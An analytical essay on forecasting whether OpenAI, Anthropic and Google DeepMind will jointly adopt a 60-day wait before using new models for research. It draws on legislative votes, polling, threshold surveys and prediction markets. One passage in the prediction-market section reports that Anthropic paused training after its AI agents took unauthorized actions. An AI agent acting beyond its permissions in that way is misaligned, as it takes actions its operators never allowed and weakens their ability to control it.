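A recorded vote can be no better evidence of commitment than a signature if legislators know the bill won't become law. In December 2015 the Senate voted to repeal much of President Obama's health care law, knowing that he would veto the bill, which he did. In July 2017, with President Trump ready to sign, the Senate rejected nearly the same repeal by 55 votes to 45. Six Republicans who had voted for repeal in 2015 voted against it.

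Divided government should last until the end of Trump's term, according to NPR's *Democrats win the Senate, setting up divided government* (2026). That puts AI bills in the same position as the 2015 repeal. If House Democrats pass a pause in 2027, some of them will vote for it because they expect a veto. A forecaster can look for votes that would have consequences even under divided government, such as a vote to attach a mandatory wait to the annual defense bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

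The nuclear freeze movement shows that lawmakers can vote for a policy that is still far from taking effect. In the early 1980s, a large American movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On August 5, 1982, the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with one that backed President Reagan's approach to arms talks. That autumn, voters in nine of the ten states that held referendums on a freeze approved it, and Democrats gained 26 House seats. On May 4, 1983, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

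An observer who judged in August 1982 that the House was close to passing a nuclear freeze resolution would have been right. Support rose by 76 votes over the next nine months. New members explain only part of that increase. Amendments had also made the text easier to accept, including one that would have ended the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time.

There was no freeze, however. The Senate rejected it in October 1983, by 58 votes to 40. Reagan opposed it throughout, and the 278 House votes for it were seven short of the two-thirds of those voting needed to override a veto. Even if the resolution had become law, it could only have told the president to seek an agreement, which the Soviet Union would then have had to accept and keep. The House was not very committed either. On May 24, less than three weeks after voting for the freeze, it voted 239 to 186 to release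 money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. A forecaster could have found out how firm support for the freeze was by comparing the names in the two House votes.

The movement may have mattered in other ways. The historian Lawrence Wittner credits antinuclear campaigners with helping to push Reagan towards negotiation, and in 1987 Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. But someone who had forecast a freeze would still have been wrong, because the treaty was a different agreement, signed four years later with a new Soviet leader.

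A House majority for a pause could form quickly in 2027, as one did for the nuclear freeze in 1983, without changing the positions of the Senate, the president or China. For the 60-day wait, I would give such a vote a factor of at most about 1.2, and the introduction of the Sanders–Casar bill barely more than 1. If ten Republican senators co-sponsored a mandatory wait, a factor of 3 would be reasonable, partly because the three companies might then adopt the rule themselves, hoping to avoid something stricter.

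### The tally of British parliamentarians

In Britain, ControlAI, a group that wants superintelligence prohibited, asks politicians to sign a statement that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems with binding rules. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by December 2025, though the statement isn't attached to a bill.

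The tally of a hundred includes members of the House of Lords, who can delay most bills but not stop them, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the 326 votes that make a majority in the House of Commons. The campaign has also lobbied members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who don't vote at Westminster. A forecaster should count only the MPs, and separate those in the governing party from the rest.

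Even 326 MPs' signatures would not produce a law. A British government with a majority largely controls what the Commons votes on, so the people whose support matters most are the prime minister and a few other ministers. Ministers have to support government policy in public and would not normally sign a statement that went beyond it, so their absence from the list is no evidence of what they think. British MPs have also long signed early day motions, which are formal statements of opinion that almost never lead to a debate, and signing ControlAI's statement is about as easy.

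The tally has one advantage over an open letter, because the campaign knows whom it asked. In the spring of 2025, it reported that about one in three of the politicians it had briefed had agreed to sign. A rise in that share to two in three among MPs of the governing party would show a real change in opinion, whereas the total can rise just because the campaign holds more meetings. Politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than the rest, so the share probably overstates support in Parliament as a whole.

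Britain also has some power over the model question because Google DeepMind, one of the three companies, has its headquarters in London. A British law could bind it, though Google might respond by moving the work. The tally of parliamentarians who signed the statement should get a ratio of about 1 on its own. A government bill with a mandatory wait should get a much higher ratio, whether 100 parliamentarians had signed or none.

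## Read polls for opinion, salience and beliefs about others

When few legislators support a bill to slow AI, its backers often cite polls showing that most of the public does. These polls measure opinion, meaning which side of an issue people take. Polls can also measure salience, which is how much the issue matters to people compared with other issues, and what people believe everyone else thinks. Most people might want AI to slow down but not think about the issue when voting, or not realize that most others agree with them.

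### Opinion before and after the summer of 2026

In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of American adults said AI in the United States is developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27 percent said the pace is about right (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. About three-quarters of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans chose "too fast".

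That is a solid result about speed, but people can dislike the speed of AI development and still oppose every proposal to reduce it.

Other pollsters got different numbers. An Economist/YouGov poll in May put the share saying "too fast" at 71 percent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a share of only half among 1,502 registered voters polled in September. These gaps more likely reflect differences in wording and sampling than changes in opinion, so putting the three polls on one graph would misleadingly show concern collapsing over the summer and recovering within weeks.

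It is safer to compare answers to a question that one pollster has repeated. Quinnipiac University has asked about harm and jobs (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026; GovTech, *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*, 2026). Fox News has asked voters how worried they are (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). Gallup has asked workers about their own jobs (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026). It has also asked adults about their trust in businesses, and updated that series this year (Gallup, 2026).

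| What people said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| They are extremely or very worried about AI | 56% (2023) | 63% (December 2025) |
| Technology could make their own job obsolete | 20% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| They trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |

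Opinion has clearly turned against AI, but mostly before the events that made a slowdown seem possible. Quinnipiac asked again about harm in late September, after the attack on Hugging Face, the employees' statement and Amodei's call for pacing. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53 percent expected more harm than good from AI, little changed from March.

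Support for caution was already high in 2025. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* describes a poll from that year in which 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress. Companies were not slowing down then, and the coalition was far from its threshold, so a similar majority a year later is poor evidence that the coalition is now close.

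### A ban, China and jobs

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on what else people can choose. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. If the same people answered both questions, more than a third of them must have supported both.

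Quinnipiac asked people to choose among four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose to slow down. The two surveys were a year apart and used different samples, but the options offered probably explain most of the gap between two-thirds and 30 percent. A campaigner for the Sanders–Casar bill could truthfully say that 77 percent of Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop, though most of those people preferred something milder than the bill's immediate pause.

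Milder proposals are even more popular. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative they were offered. The institute is an advocacy group and chose the alternatives, but its result agrees with Quinnipiac's. The least popular proposal it tested was preemption of state AI laws, so a bill that combined a slowdown with preemption could be less popular than its safety provisions alone.

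*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI at all. The communications firm Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters and defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. We can't infer from their opposition to a future system whether those voters would accept a delay to the models they use now.

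Mentioning China changes poll answers less than one might expect. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters whether AI should be developed carefully, to manage risks to the United States, or rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. But the word "careful" appeals to people, and a company can call itself careful without slowing down.

Voters are divided over whether to involve other countries. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 51 percent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI and 49 percent wanted it to act alone. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination and six in ten Republicans opposed it. The coalition that most needs Chinese participation therefore lacks the bipartisan support that caution in general has. A pollster could properly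 measure how China affects support for a slowdown by asking a random half of a sample whether American companies should slow down, and the other half whether they should do so even if Chinese companies did not.

Concern about jobs is widespread, but it can lead people to support policies that would not slow frontier AI. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said the government should give high priority to protecting workers, and as many said the same about keeping AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press, was most worried about losing work to self-driving trucks. A ban on driverless trucks would meet that concern without delaying any training runs. A forecaster should not count rising fear for jobs as rising support for a 60-day wait.

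Voters also disagree about who should act. In the December Fox News poll, 28 percent wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. A member of Congress can't assume that the eight in ten voters who want care also want Congress to impose it. People don't trust the industry much either. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

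### How many people name AI unprompted

In May 2026, 77 percent of voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The same month, Gallup asked adults an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Fewer than one in 200 named anything to do with computers or technology.

The two results are compatible because people will call almost any serious subject urgent when an interviewer raises it. The open question measures salience better, since people have to think of the subject themselves.

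Gallup has no separate category for AI when it asks people to name the most important problem. The closest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which Gallup (2026) recorded at 1 percent in April and below half a percent in every other month from January to July. The July poll had 1,200 respondents, so perhaps five at most gave an answer in that category. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* lists the category at 1 percent in both August and September. In September, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent the cost of living and 10 percent immigration.

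Some people who worry about AI may be counted in other categories. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI might say "unemployment", which 1 percent named in September, and another 5 percent named miscellaneous noneconomic problems. Even if all those answers had been about AI, the total would have been only about 7 percent.

A rise from below half a percent to 1 percent is also too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July, therefore had no clear effect on public priorities. Interviews for the September poll began on September 1, so some people answered before Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Polls after September will better measure the effect of those events.

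AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about in the September poll that Gold reported. Giving people a list of issues should make them more likely to choose AI, because they don't have to think of it themselves. The poll was for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who favors AI regulation, so its sponsor had no obvious reason to want that result.

### The November midterms

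These figures make it unlikely that views on frontier AI decided many votes in November. Even voters who cared about it had no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats to handle AI better, 21 percent trusted the Republicans, and 39 percent thought neither could do a good job. Two-thirds disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but many of them probably disapproved of him for other reasons too. Widespread unhappiness with the government and the economy can explain the Democrats' gains without AI.

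Data centers are the most plausible exception. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans oppose building one in their area, and 48 percent strongly oppose it. The Associated Press reported in October that data centers had taken a prominent role in major races, and they could have decided a close one. But a voter who objects to noise or higher electricity bills may be content for the company to build somewhere else. To show that data centers changed a result, researchers would have to compare similar districts with and without proposed sites, and even then they would learn little about support for pacing.

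Mousicos suggested just before the election that fear of AI could influence it. That inference relied on what voters thought about superintelligence, but people often hold strong opinions that don't affect their vote.

### Why a stable majority seldom moves legislators

Suppose a legislator's district has 300,000 voters whose opinions divide as they do nationally. About 192,000 of them think AI is moving too fast and 24,000 think it is moving too slowly. If one in a hundred of the larger group would change their vote over AI, the legislator would gain 1,920 votes by supporting a slowdown. If one in ten of the smaller group would change theirs, because they work in the industry or have invested in it, the legislator would lose 2,400. Supporting a slowdown would then lose the legislator 480 votes overall, even though the larger group is eight times the size of the smaller one, and that is before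 any industry advertising.

Gun control has followed this pattern. In 2013, polls found that about 90 percent of Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. That April, a Senate proposal to extend the checks got 54 votes, six short of the number needed to end debate. Opponents were fewer, but legislators knew that many of them voted on the issue.

Legislators can take a similar warning about AI from the Bores case. The industry made him one of its main targets, and he lost his race for Congress. Candidates lose for many reasons, but another politician deciding whether to support a slowdown can see that the opposition has money and that few voters put the issue first.

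A majority that stays the same size also gives legislators no new reason to change their position. If 77 percent supported caution last year and a member of Congress did nothing, the same result this year is unlikely to change that member's mind.

But salience can rise much faster than opinion. In October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, 46 percent of Americans named terrorism as the most important problem, up from almost nobody in early September. Gallup found that mentions of economic problems fell from 39 to 20 percent over the same month. Before the end of October, Congress had passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, with only one senator voting against it. A low reading for AI in September 2026 therefore doesn't rule out a law in 2027, but a law would probably need either an event large enough to change what people worry about or leaders willing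 to act without much pressure from voters.

For the question about a 60-day wait, another poll in which 60 or 70 percent say "too fast" should get a likelihood ratio of 1. If Gallup's technology category reached 10 percent and stayed there for three months, a ratio of about 1.5 would be reasonable. The ratio would be higher for a question about whether Congress will pass a law, because legislators depend on voters more directly than AI companies do.

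### Beliefs about what others think

The support people expect a policy to have can differ greatly from the support it has. In 2022, the psychologists Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber published a survey of more than 6,000 Americans. Between 66 and 80 percent supported major climate policies such as a carbon tax, depending on the policy. On average, respondents estimated national support at only 37 to 43 percent.

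Someone who needs at least half the country to agree before speaking up for a carbon tax will stay silent if they believe that only 40 percent do. Both liberals and conservatives underestimated support, though conservatives did so by more.

There seems to be no comparable study of AI. AP-NORC could easily run one by following its question about speed with another asking what percentage of Americans would answer "too fast". People might underestimate support by less than they do for climate, because views on AI are less tied to party. Some may even overestimate it after weeks of headlines about executives calling for a slowdown. If so, an accurate poll would lower their expectations, and the coalition would be further from its threshold than its supporters believed.

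*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Movchan Agency that is the closest evidence from inside the industry. In it, 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent said they feared being blacklisted by the industry and 40 percent said they feared losing equity. Yet 72 percent said they would personally support a pause on AI capabilities, so at least half of the workers must have both kept quiet and supported a pause.

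Those workers could easily underestimate each other's support, but the survey didn't ask what they thought their colleagues wanted. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than the staff of three frontier developers, and a survey about silence may attract people who have felt silenced. The survey is therefore a weak basis for estimating thresholds at those three companies, though it is a reason to run a better one there.

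Politicians misjudge opinion as well. The political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed thousands of state-level American politicians in 2012 and 2014, and found that those in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were. A Republican senator might also not know that a small majority of Republicans think AI is moving too fast. But a senator deciding whether to be the sixtieth vote also needs to know what other senators will do, which a survey of constituents can't reveal.

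### Asking pivotal actors about their thresholds

Beliefs about others are a better guide than opinion or salience to whether a coalition is near its threshold, provided that the pollster asks the people whose decisions count. For example, Google DeepMind's leaders' beliefs about what OpenAI and Anthropic intend to do could decide whether it chooses to wait 60 days, while the public's beliefs about itself matter little to that choice. A forecaster also needs to know how much participation each actor requires, because these beliefs show only how much it expects.

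A pollster could get the other half from a purpose-built survey by asking, "Would you support this if you knew that N of your peers did?" The pollster would vary N and record where each person's answer changes from no to yes, then use those thresholds to estimate F, the share of actors whose threshold is at or below each level.

Suppose a pollster asks 46 Republican senators in confidence whether they would vote for a mandatory 60-day wait, and gets these invented answers.

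| If this many other Republicans would vote yes | Senators who would vote yes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 15 |

The pollster also asks the senators how many of their Republican colleagues would vote yes, and nearly all say two. With that expectation, two Republicans vote yes, and the bill gets 56 votes if all 54 Democrats support it. If the senators expected five, nine Republicans would vote yes and the bill would get 63 votes, enough to end debate. If they expected ten, 15 would vote yes, and the Senate could override a veto. An ordinary poll of the same senators would probably have found only about two supporters.

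For the three companies in the model question, the pollster could interview directors, chief executives and the heads of training:

> Would you support a 60-day wait at your company if you knew both other companies would adopt one the same day? What if only one of them would? How likely do you think each of them is to answer yes?

Together, the answers show what stands in the way. If leaders at all three companies would join two rivals but each thinks the rivals will probably refuse, the main obstacle is their beliefs about each other. If leaders at one company would refuse even if both rivals joined, better information won't produce a coalition of three. A company whose leaders would join just one rival could be the first to recruit, since it doesn't need the whole coalition to form at once.

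Such a survey would cover perhaps ten people at each company, so even anonymous totals could reveal who said what. To avoid this, the pollster might publish only whether most leaders at all three companies said yes. Company lawyers might object that a third party was passing intentions between competitors, which can raise its own antitrust questions. Publishing the result could also change the expectations the survey measured.

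People may also give answers that hide what they think. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Levin 2026) studied a consulting firm whose staff filled in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI interviewer. In 20 to 41 percent of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favorable rating, the staff member rated a theme favorably and later voiced a substantive concern about it. Many people softened their concerns even in the interview. A single yes or no from an AI executive could hide just as much, so the pollster should follow it with a conversation about how sure the executive is and what would change the answer.

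Despite these problems, a confidential answer has an advantage over a public pledge, because an executive gains no public credit for saying yes. If most leaders at all three companies said they would adopt the wait alongside the other two, a likelihood ratio of about 3 would be reasonable. That is twice the ratio for Anthropic's June statement but well below the 10 for a signed contract, because the answers wouldn't bind anyone. If most leaders at even one company said they would refuse the wait even if both rivals joined, the ratio should be about 0.3.

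## Combine the readings into one probability

A forecaster uses a likelihood ratio to update a starting probability, which has to be chosen separately. If most leaders at the three companies privately said they would adopt a 60-day wait together, and the forecaster gave that evidence a ratio of 3, a starting probability of 5 percent would rise to 14 percent, and one of 50 percent would rise to 75 percent. To produce a forecast, the forecaster fixes the question, chooses a base rate, gives each indicator a ratio, corrects for overlap between indicators and states a range.

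### Fix the question

*Pause For Thought* describes a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but couldn't agree on what a "pause" meant, whether one was possible or whether it would help. The model question avoids the disagreement about meaning by specifying a rule, three companies and a date.

It asks about an event, however, while the likelihood ratios are about a condition. They help to judge whether the coalition is so near its tipping point that one more adopter would bring in the rest. A coalition can be near and still produce nothing because nobody goes first. The two probabilities are related by

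P(yes) = P(near) × P(yes | near) + P(not near) × P(yes | not near).

Suppose a coalition near its threshold has a 40 percent chance of producing a yes in time. If it is not near, the chance might be 1 percent, mainly because a law could impose the rule. A 5 percent probability of being near then gives about a 3 percent probability of a yes. Even a 50 percent probability of being near gives only about a 20 percent probability of a yes.

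### Choose a base rate

The base rate, meaning the probability before considering any current evidence, has to come from similar cases. Companies have sometimes restrained themselves quickly. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, and within three days Amazon and Microsoft said they would not sell theirs to American police for the time being. But none of the three earned much from the technology. American distillers kept liquor advertisements off the radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, until Seagram began advertising in 1996, but they kept selling liquor throughout.

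Campaigns against a profitable product usually take longer. In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987, governments agreed to cut production. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, could expect to sell substitutes, but a frontier developer has no substitute for its next model.

Arms control is a closer parallel for rivals who fear falling behind. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt to nuclear tests in April 1954. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. A similar agreement on AI could begin and collapse before the model question's closing date, in which case the answer would be no.

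The ozone campaign took 13 years to succeed and the test moratorium about four and a half, which implies a yearly chance of success between 8 and 22 percent. But both campaigns succeeded, and people forget most campaigns that fail. If one campaign in four ever succeeds, the range falls to between 2 and 5.5 percent. One in four is a guess, because nobody has a complete list of failures.

The AI record is too short to narrow this range. Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions*, a play-money market on limits to large training runs by January 2025, resolved no. The 2023 pause letter produced no joint slowdown in three years. But even a campaign with a 5.5 percent chance of success each year would have an 84 percent chance of not succeeding in its first three years.

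The model question has about 13 months left, so annual rates need little adjustment. Under the formula above, a 2 percent chance of a yes corresponds to about a 2.5 percent chance that the coalition is near its threshold, 3 percent corresponds to about 5 percent, and 5.5 percent corresponds to about 12 percent.

### Multiply the ratios and correct for overlap

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5 percent probability that the threshold is near, or odds of 1 to 19, and then sees a letter, a bill and a poll, each three times as likely if the threshold is near as if it isn't. If the three are independent, the forecaster multiplies the odds by 3 three times and gets 27 to 19, or 59 percent. If all three reflect the same news event, they contain no more information than the event did, so the forecaster should multiply by 3 only once and get 3 to 19, or 14 percent.

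Most real cases fall between these extremes. The correct ratio for each new indicator depends on what the forecaster already knows. In an ordinary month, the chance of a new bill to slow AI might be 30 percent if the coalition is near its threshold and 10 percent if it is not, a ratio of 3. In the month after a serious accident, legislators would want to respond either way, so the chances might be 90 and 80 percent, a ratio of about 1.1.

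AI indicators overlap heavily because one incident can set off most of them. An accident can lead campaigners to write a letter, legislators to introduce a bill and pollsters to ask about AI, all in the same month. One organization can also produce several indicators, as the Future of Life Institute does with its open letters and its poll.

When the conditional chances are too hard to guess, a rougher method is to estimate what fraction of the evidence from each later indicator is new and raise that indicator's ratio to that power. If the bill and the poll are each half new, each ratio of 3 becomes the square root of 3, about 1.7. The combined ratio is then 9, and the probability is 32 percent.

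| Starting probability | All from one event | Bill and poll half new | All independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 7% | 19% | 41% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% | 59% |
| 12% | 29% | 55% | 79% |

Moving from the lowest starting probability to the highest quadruples the final probability when the evidence is weak, but only doubles it when the evidence is strong. A forecaster with weak evidence should therefore spend more time estimating the starting probability than calculating likelihood ratios to three decimal places.

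### Rank the indicators

The table ranks the five indicators from most to least useful for the question about a 60-day wait, based on the five tests for an informative observable. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Indicator | Costly to fake? | Reveals conditions? | From people who decide? | Independent? | Hard to inflate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers' pledges | Low: a company loses little until rivals act | High: some state what rivals must do | High: executives speak for the company | Low: rivals answer each other within days | Medium: few companies, but each can make many statements |
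| 2. Employee petitions | Medium: signers may risk their jobs, unless management approves | Low: few say how many colleagues must join | Medium: a pretraining team could hold up a run | Low: staff react to the same incidents as executives | Medium: outsiders know roughly how many people could sign |
| 3. Bills and co-sponsors | Low: a co-sponsor need not vote for the bill | Medium: the votes needed are public, but members' conditions are not | Medium: Congress could bind all three companies, subject to a veto | Low: sponsors follow the headlines | Medium: only members can sign, but allies sign easily |
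| 4. Polls | Low: an answer costs nothing | Low: pollsters rarely ask about conditions | Low: the public doesn't run the companies | Medium: some appear on a fixed schedule | Medium: random samples help, but wording can shift the result |
| 5. Open letters | Low: most signers give up nothing | Low: most state a demand without a condition | Low: few signers control a training run | Low: organizers often write after an incident | Low: publicity and advertising add names |

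Someone forecasting a federal law should rank bills first and move polls up. A single strong example can also change the order. A petition in which a third of a pretraining team threatened to stop work would deserve more weight than any pledge developers made in 2026.

### Add the evidence against

Campaigners publicize signs of a slowdown, but few people announce that a company has carried on as usual. A forecaster therefore has to search for evidence that the coalition is far from its threshold, and give that evidence a ratio in the same way.

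Spending on computing power is the most visible candidate, but much of it follows from old decisions. OpenAI and its partners announced the $500 billion Stargate data center project in January 2025, so construction in 2027 will reveal little about what OpenAI wants then. And a company that adopted a 60-day wait would still need computers to serve its customers. New contracts are more informative, particularly if they commit a developer to using more computing power for AI research.

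Model releases also deserve a ratio close to 1, because the wait restricts research with a new model, not sales. A strong release by an outsider can matter more. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that it scored 55 on an independent index, against 53 for the leading models of OpenAI and Google. The closer such a rival is, the more the three American companies could lose by waiting, so a ratio of about 0.9 seems fair.

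Whether hiring is evidence for or against a plan to wait 60 days depends on the kind of jobs, not the number. A company that recruits researchers to start using each new model within days to develop its successor probably doesn't plan to wait, but one that recruits staff to keep new models away from research teams might.

Fast progress is not necessarily evidence against a slowdown. At the doubled speed that METR estimated for Anthropic, a company that waits 60 days gives up as much progress as it previously would have in 120 days, but it also avoids more risk. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI systems able to replace all of a company's human researchers will arrive in 2027. That forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so using it as evidence that none is coming would be circular.

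OpenAI's decision to start a larger training run a month after endorsing the employees' statement is better evidence. The company might have had a 72 percent chance of starting the run if it were near its threshold and a 90 percent chance if it were not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8.

Choosing some evidence in advance also helps. Suppose neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has adopted even a 14-day wait by the end of March 2027. The chance of that might be 50 percent if the coalition is near its threshold and 90 percent if it is not, so the forecaster would multiply the odds that it is near by about 0.56. Writing these estimates down in December makes it harder to explain away the lack of a wait in April.

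### Work out the estimate

The next table combines the ratios suggested for the 60-day wait. Anthropic's November steps come first because they are the only entry where a company gave something up to slow down. Their ratio of 1.8 assumes a 45 percent chance that Anthropic would have taken them if the coalition were near its threshold and a 25 percent chance if it were not. The right-hand column allows for what a forecaster already knows from the rows above.

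| Evidence | Ratio alone | Ratio after overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait and delayed run | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic's June statement | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Coxon's resignation | 1.1 | 1 |
| Open letters | 1.1 | 1 |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 1.05 | 1 |
| Polls | 1 | 1 |
| Dismissals at OpenAI | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI's larger training run | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0.9 | 0.9 |
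| **Product** | **2.7** | **1.5** |

The June statement falls to 1.2 because Anthropic's later actions already show much of what the statement revealed about the company's intentions. The resignation, the letters and the bill fall to 1 because they mostly repeat concerns the employees' statement had made public, or respond to the same incidents.

If the forecaster starts at 5 percent, a ratio of 1.5 raises the probability that the coalition is near its threshold to about 7.5 percent. The formula then gives about a 4 percent probability of a yes. Ignoring overlap would have given about 6 percent, and the difference is small only because the ratios are small.

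To get a range, the forecaster can repeat the calculation with less favorable and more favorable assumptions. A starting point of 2.5 percent, a combined ratio of 1 and a 20 percent chance that a near coalition produces a yes in time give 1.5 percent. A starting point of 12 percent, a ratio of 3 and a 60 percent chance give 18 percent. All three assumptions are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, so the forecaster could fairly report a narrower range, such as "about 4 percent, probably between 2 and 12". The inputs are too imprecise to support a figure such as 3.9 percent.

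### Compare the result with markets and forecasting platforms

Several platforms have asked about a pause, though none of the questions below matches the model question. Metaculus combines probabilities submitted by volunteers. The closest match is its *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023). It also asked about a single company in *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024). Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where people bet money. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) recorded Kalshi's price, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported Polymarket's.

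| What had to happen | Probability | Date | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026, at least three frontier labs "issue a joint statement committing to constrain their AI's capabilities" (Metaculus) | 10%, later 0.5% | June and November 2025 | 58, later 59 forecasters |
| Before 2026, one of three labs announces it is "pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons" (Metaculus) | 2.5%, later 0.1% | June and November 2025 | 85, later 133 forecasters |
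| By the end of 2026, the head of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet will "publicly commit to specific limitations" on AI autonomy (Metaculus) | 22% | October 2025 | 47 forecasters |
| Before 2027, any of four companies will "pause any AI research training or development for safety reasons" (ClearMarket) | 10% | June 3, 2026 | About $5,000 traded |
| "Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month" (24/7 Wall St.) | 40% | October 10, 2026 | Number of traders not reported |

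In June 2025, forecasters thought a joint statement by three labs was four times as likely as a pause by one, which is consistent because a statement about constraining capabilities commits a company to much less than stopping its largest training runs does. The probability depends at least as much on the action as on the number of members. This is partly why an estimate of 4 percent for a 60-day wait at three companies can be reasonable, even after a year in which talk of slowing became common.

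Forecasts like these should also fall as the deadline approaches. If the monthly chance had stayed constant, 10 percent in June would have become 2 or 3 percent by mid-November. The forecast fell further, to 0.5 percent, so the forecasters had probably become more doubtful. By the same reasoning, a 4 percent estimate for the model question in December 2026 should fall to about 2 percent by the middle of 2027 if nothing relevant happens.

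The Kalshi market shows how a loosely worded question can mislead. It pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses work on any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. In August, OpenAI paused work that it thought could pose critical cybersecurity risks, and by September 1 Anthropic had paused some training and evaluations after its agents took unauthorized actions (International Business Times, *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents*, 2026). Both pauses appear to satisfy the wording, so an event that traders had given a one-in-ten chance seems to have happened twice within three months, without a coalition. The market also depends on The New York Times verifying a pause, as Longterm Wiki points out, so traders are partly betting on what the newspaper will print.

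The 40 percent on Polymarket is likewise about one company. On the same day, traders there gave only a 6 percent chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). That figure should probably have been higher if they expected Anthropic's pause to spread into a long halt across the industry. *Financial costs of an AI pause* models an immediate fall in the S&P 500 of between 19 and 36 percent, with a central figure of 28. At that central figure, each 10-point rise in the probability of such a pause should lower the index by nearly 3 percent. A calm stock market is therefore evidence against an imminent long pause, but a 60-day wait would cost investors much less and might barely move the market.

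Thin trading is another reason for caution. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) notes that markets become more accurate with more bettors, both in theory and in practice. ClearMarket recorded $4 of trading on the Kalshi question in 24 hours, so one person with a strong opinion could have moved the price.

A forecaster normally shouldn't multiply a market price into the estimate as one more indicator, since traders have read the same news. The exception is when some traders have inside knowledge. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* describes a market from May 2023 on whether a major statement would appear before the end of the month. Traders with no evidence of one pushed the price down from 50 to 10 percent. Buying began within hours, at first from a single user who worked on AI, and the statement came out on May 30. Many people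 would also have to know in advance about a coordinated announcement by three companies, so an unexplained jump in a well-worded market would be worth investigating.

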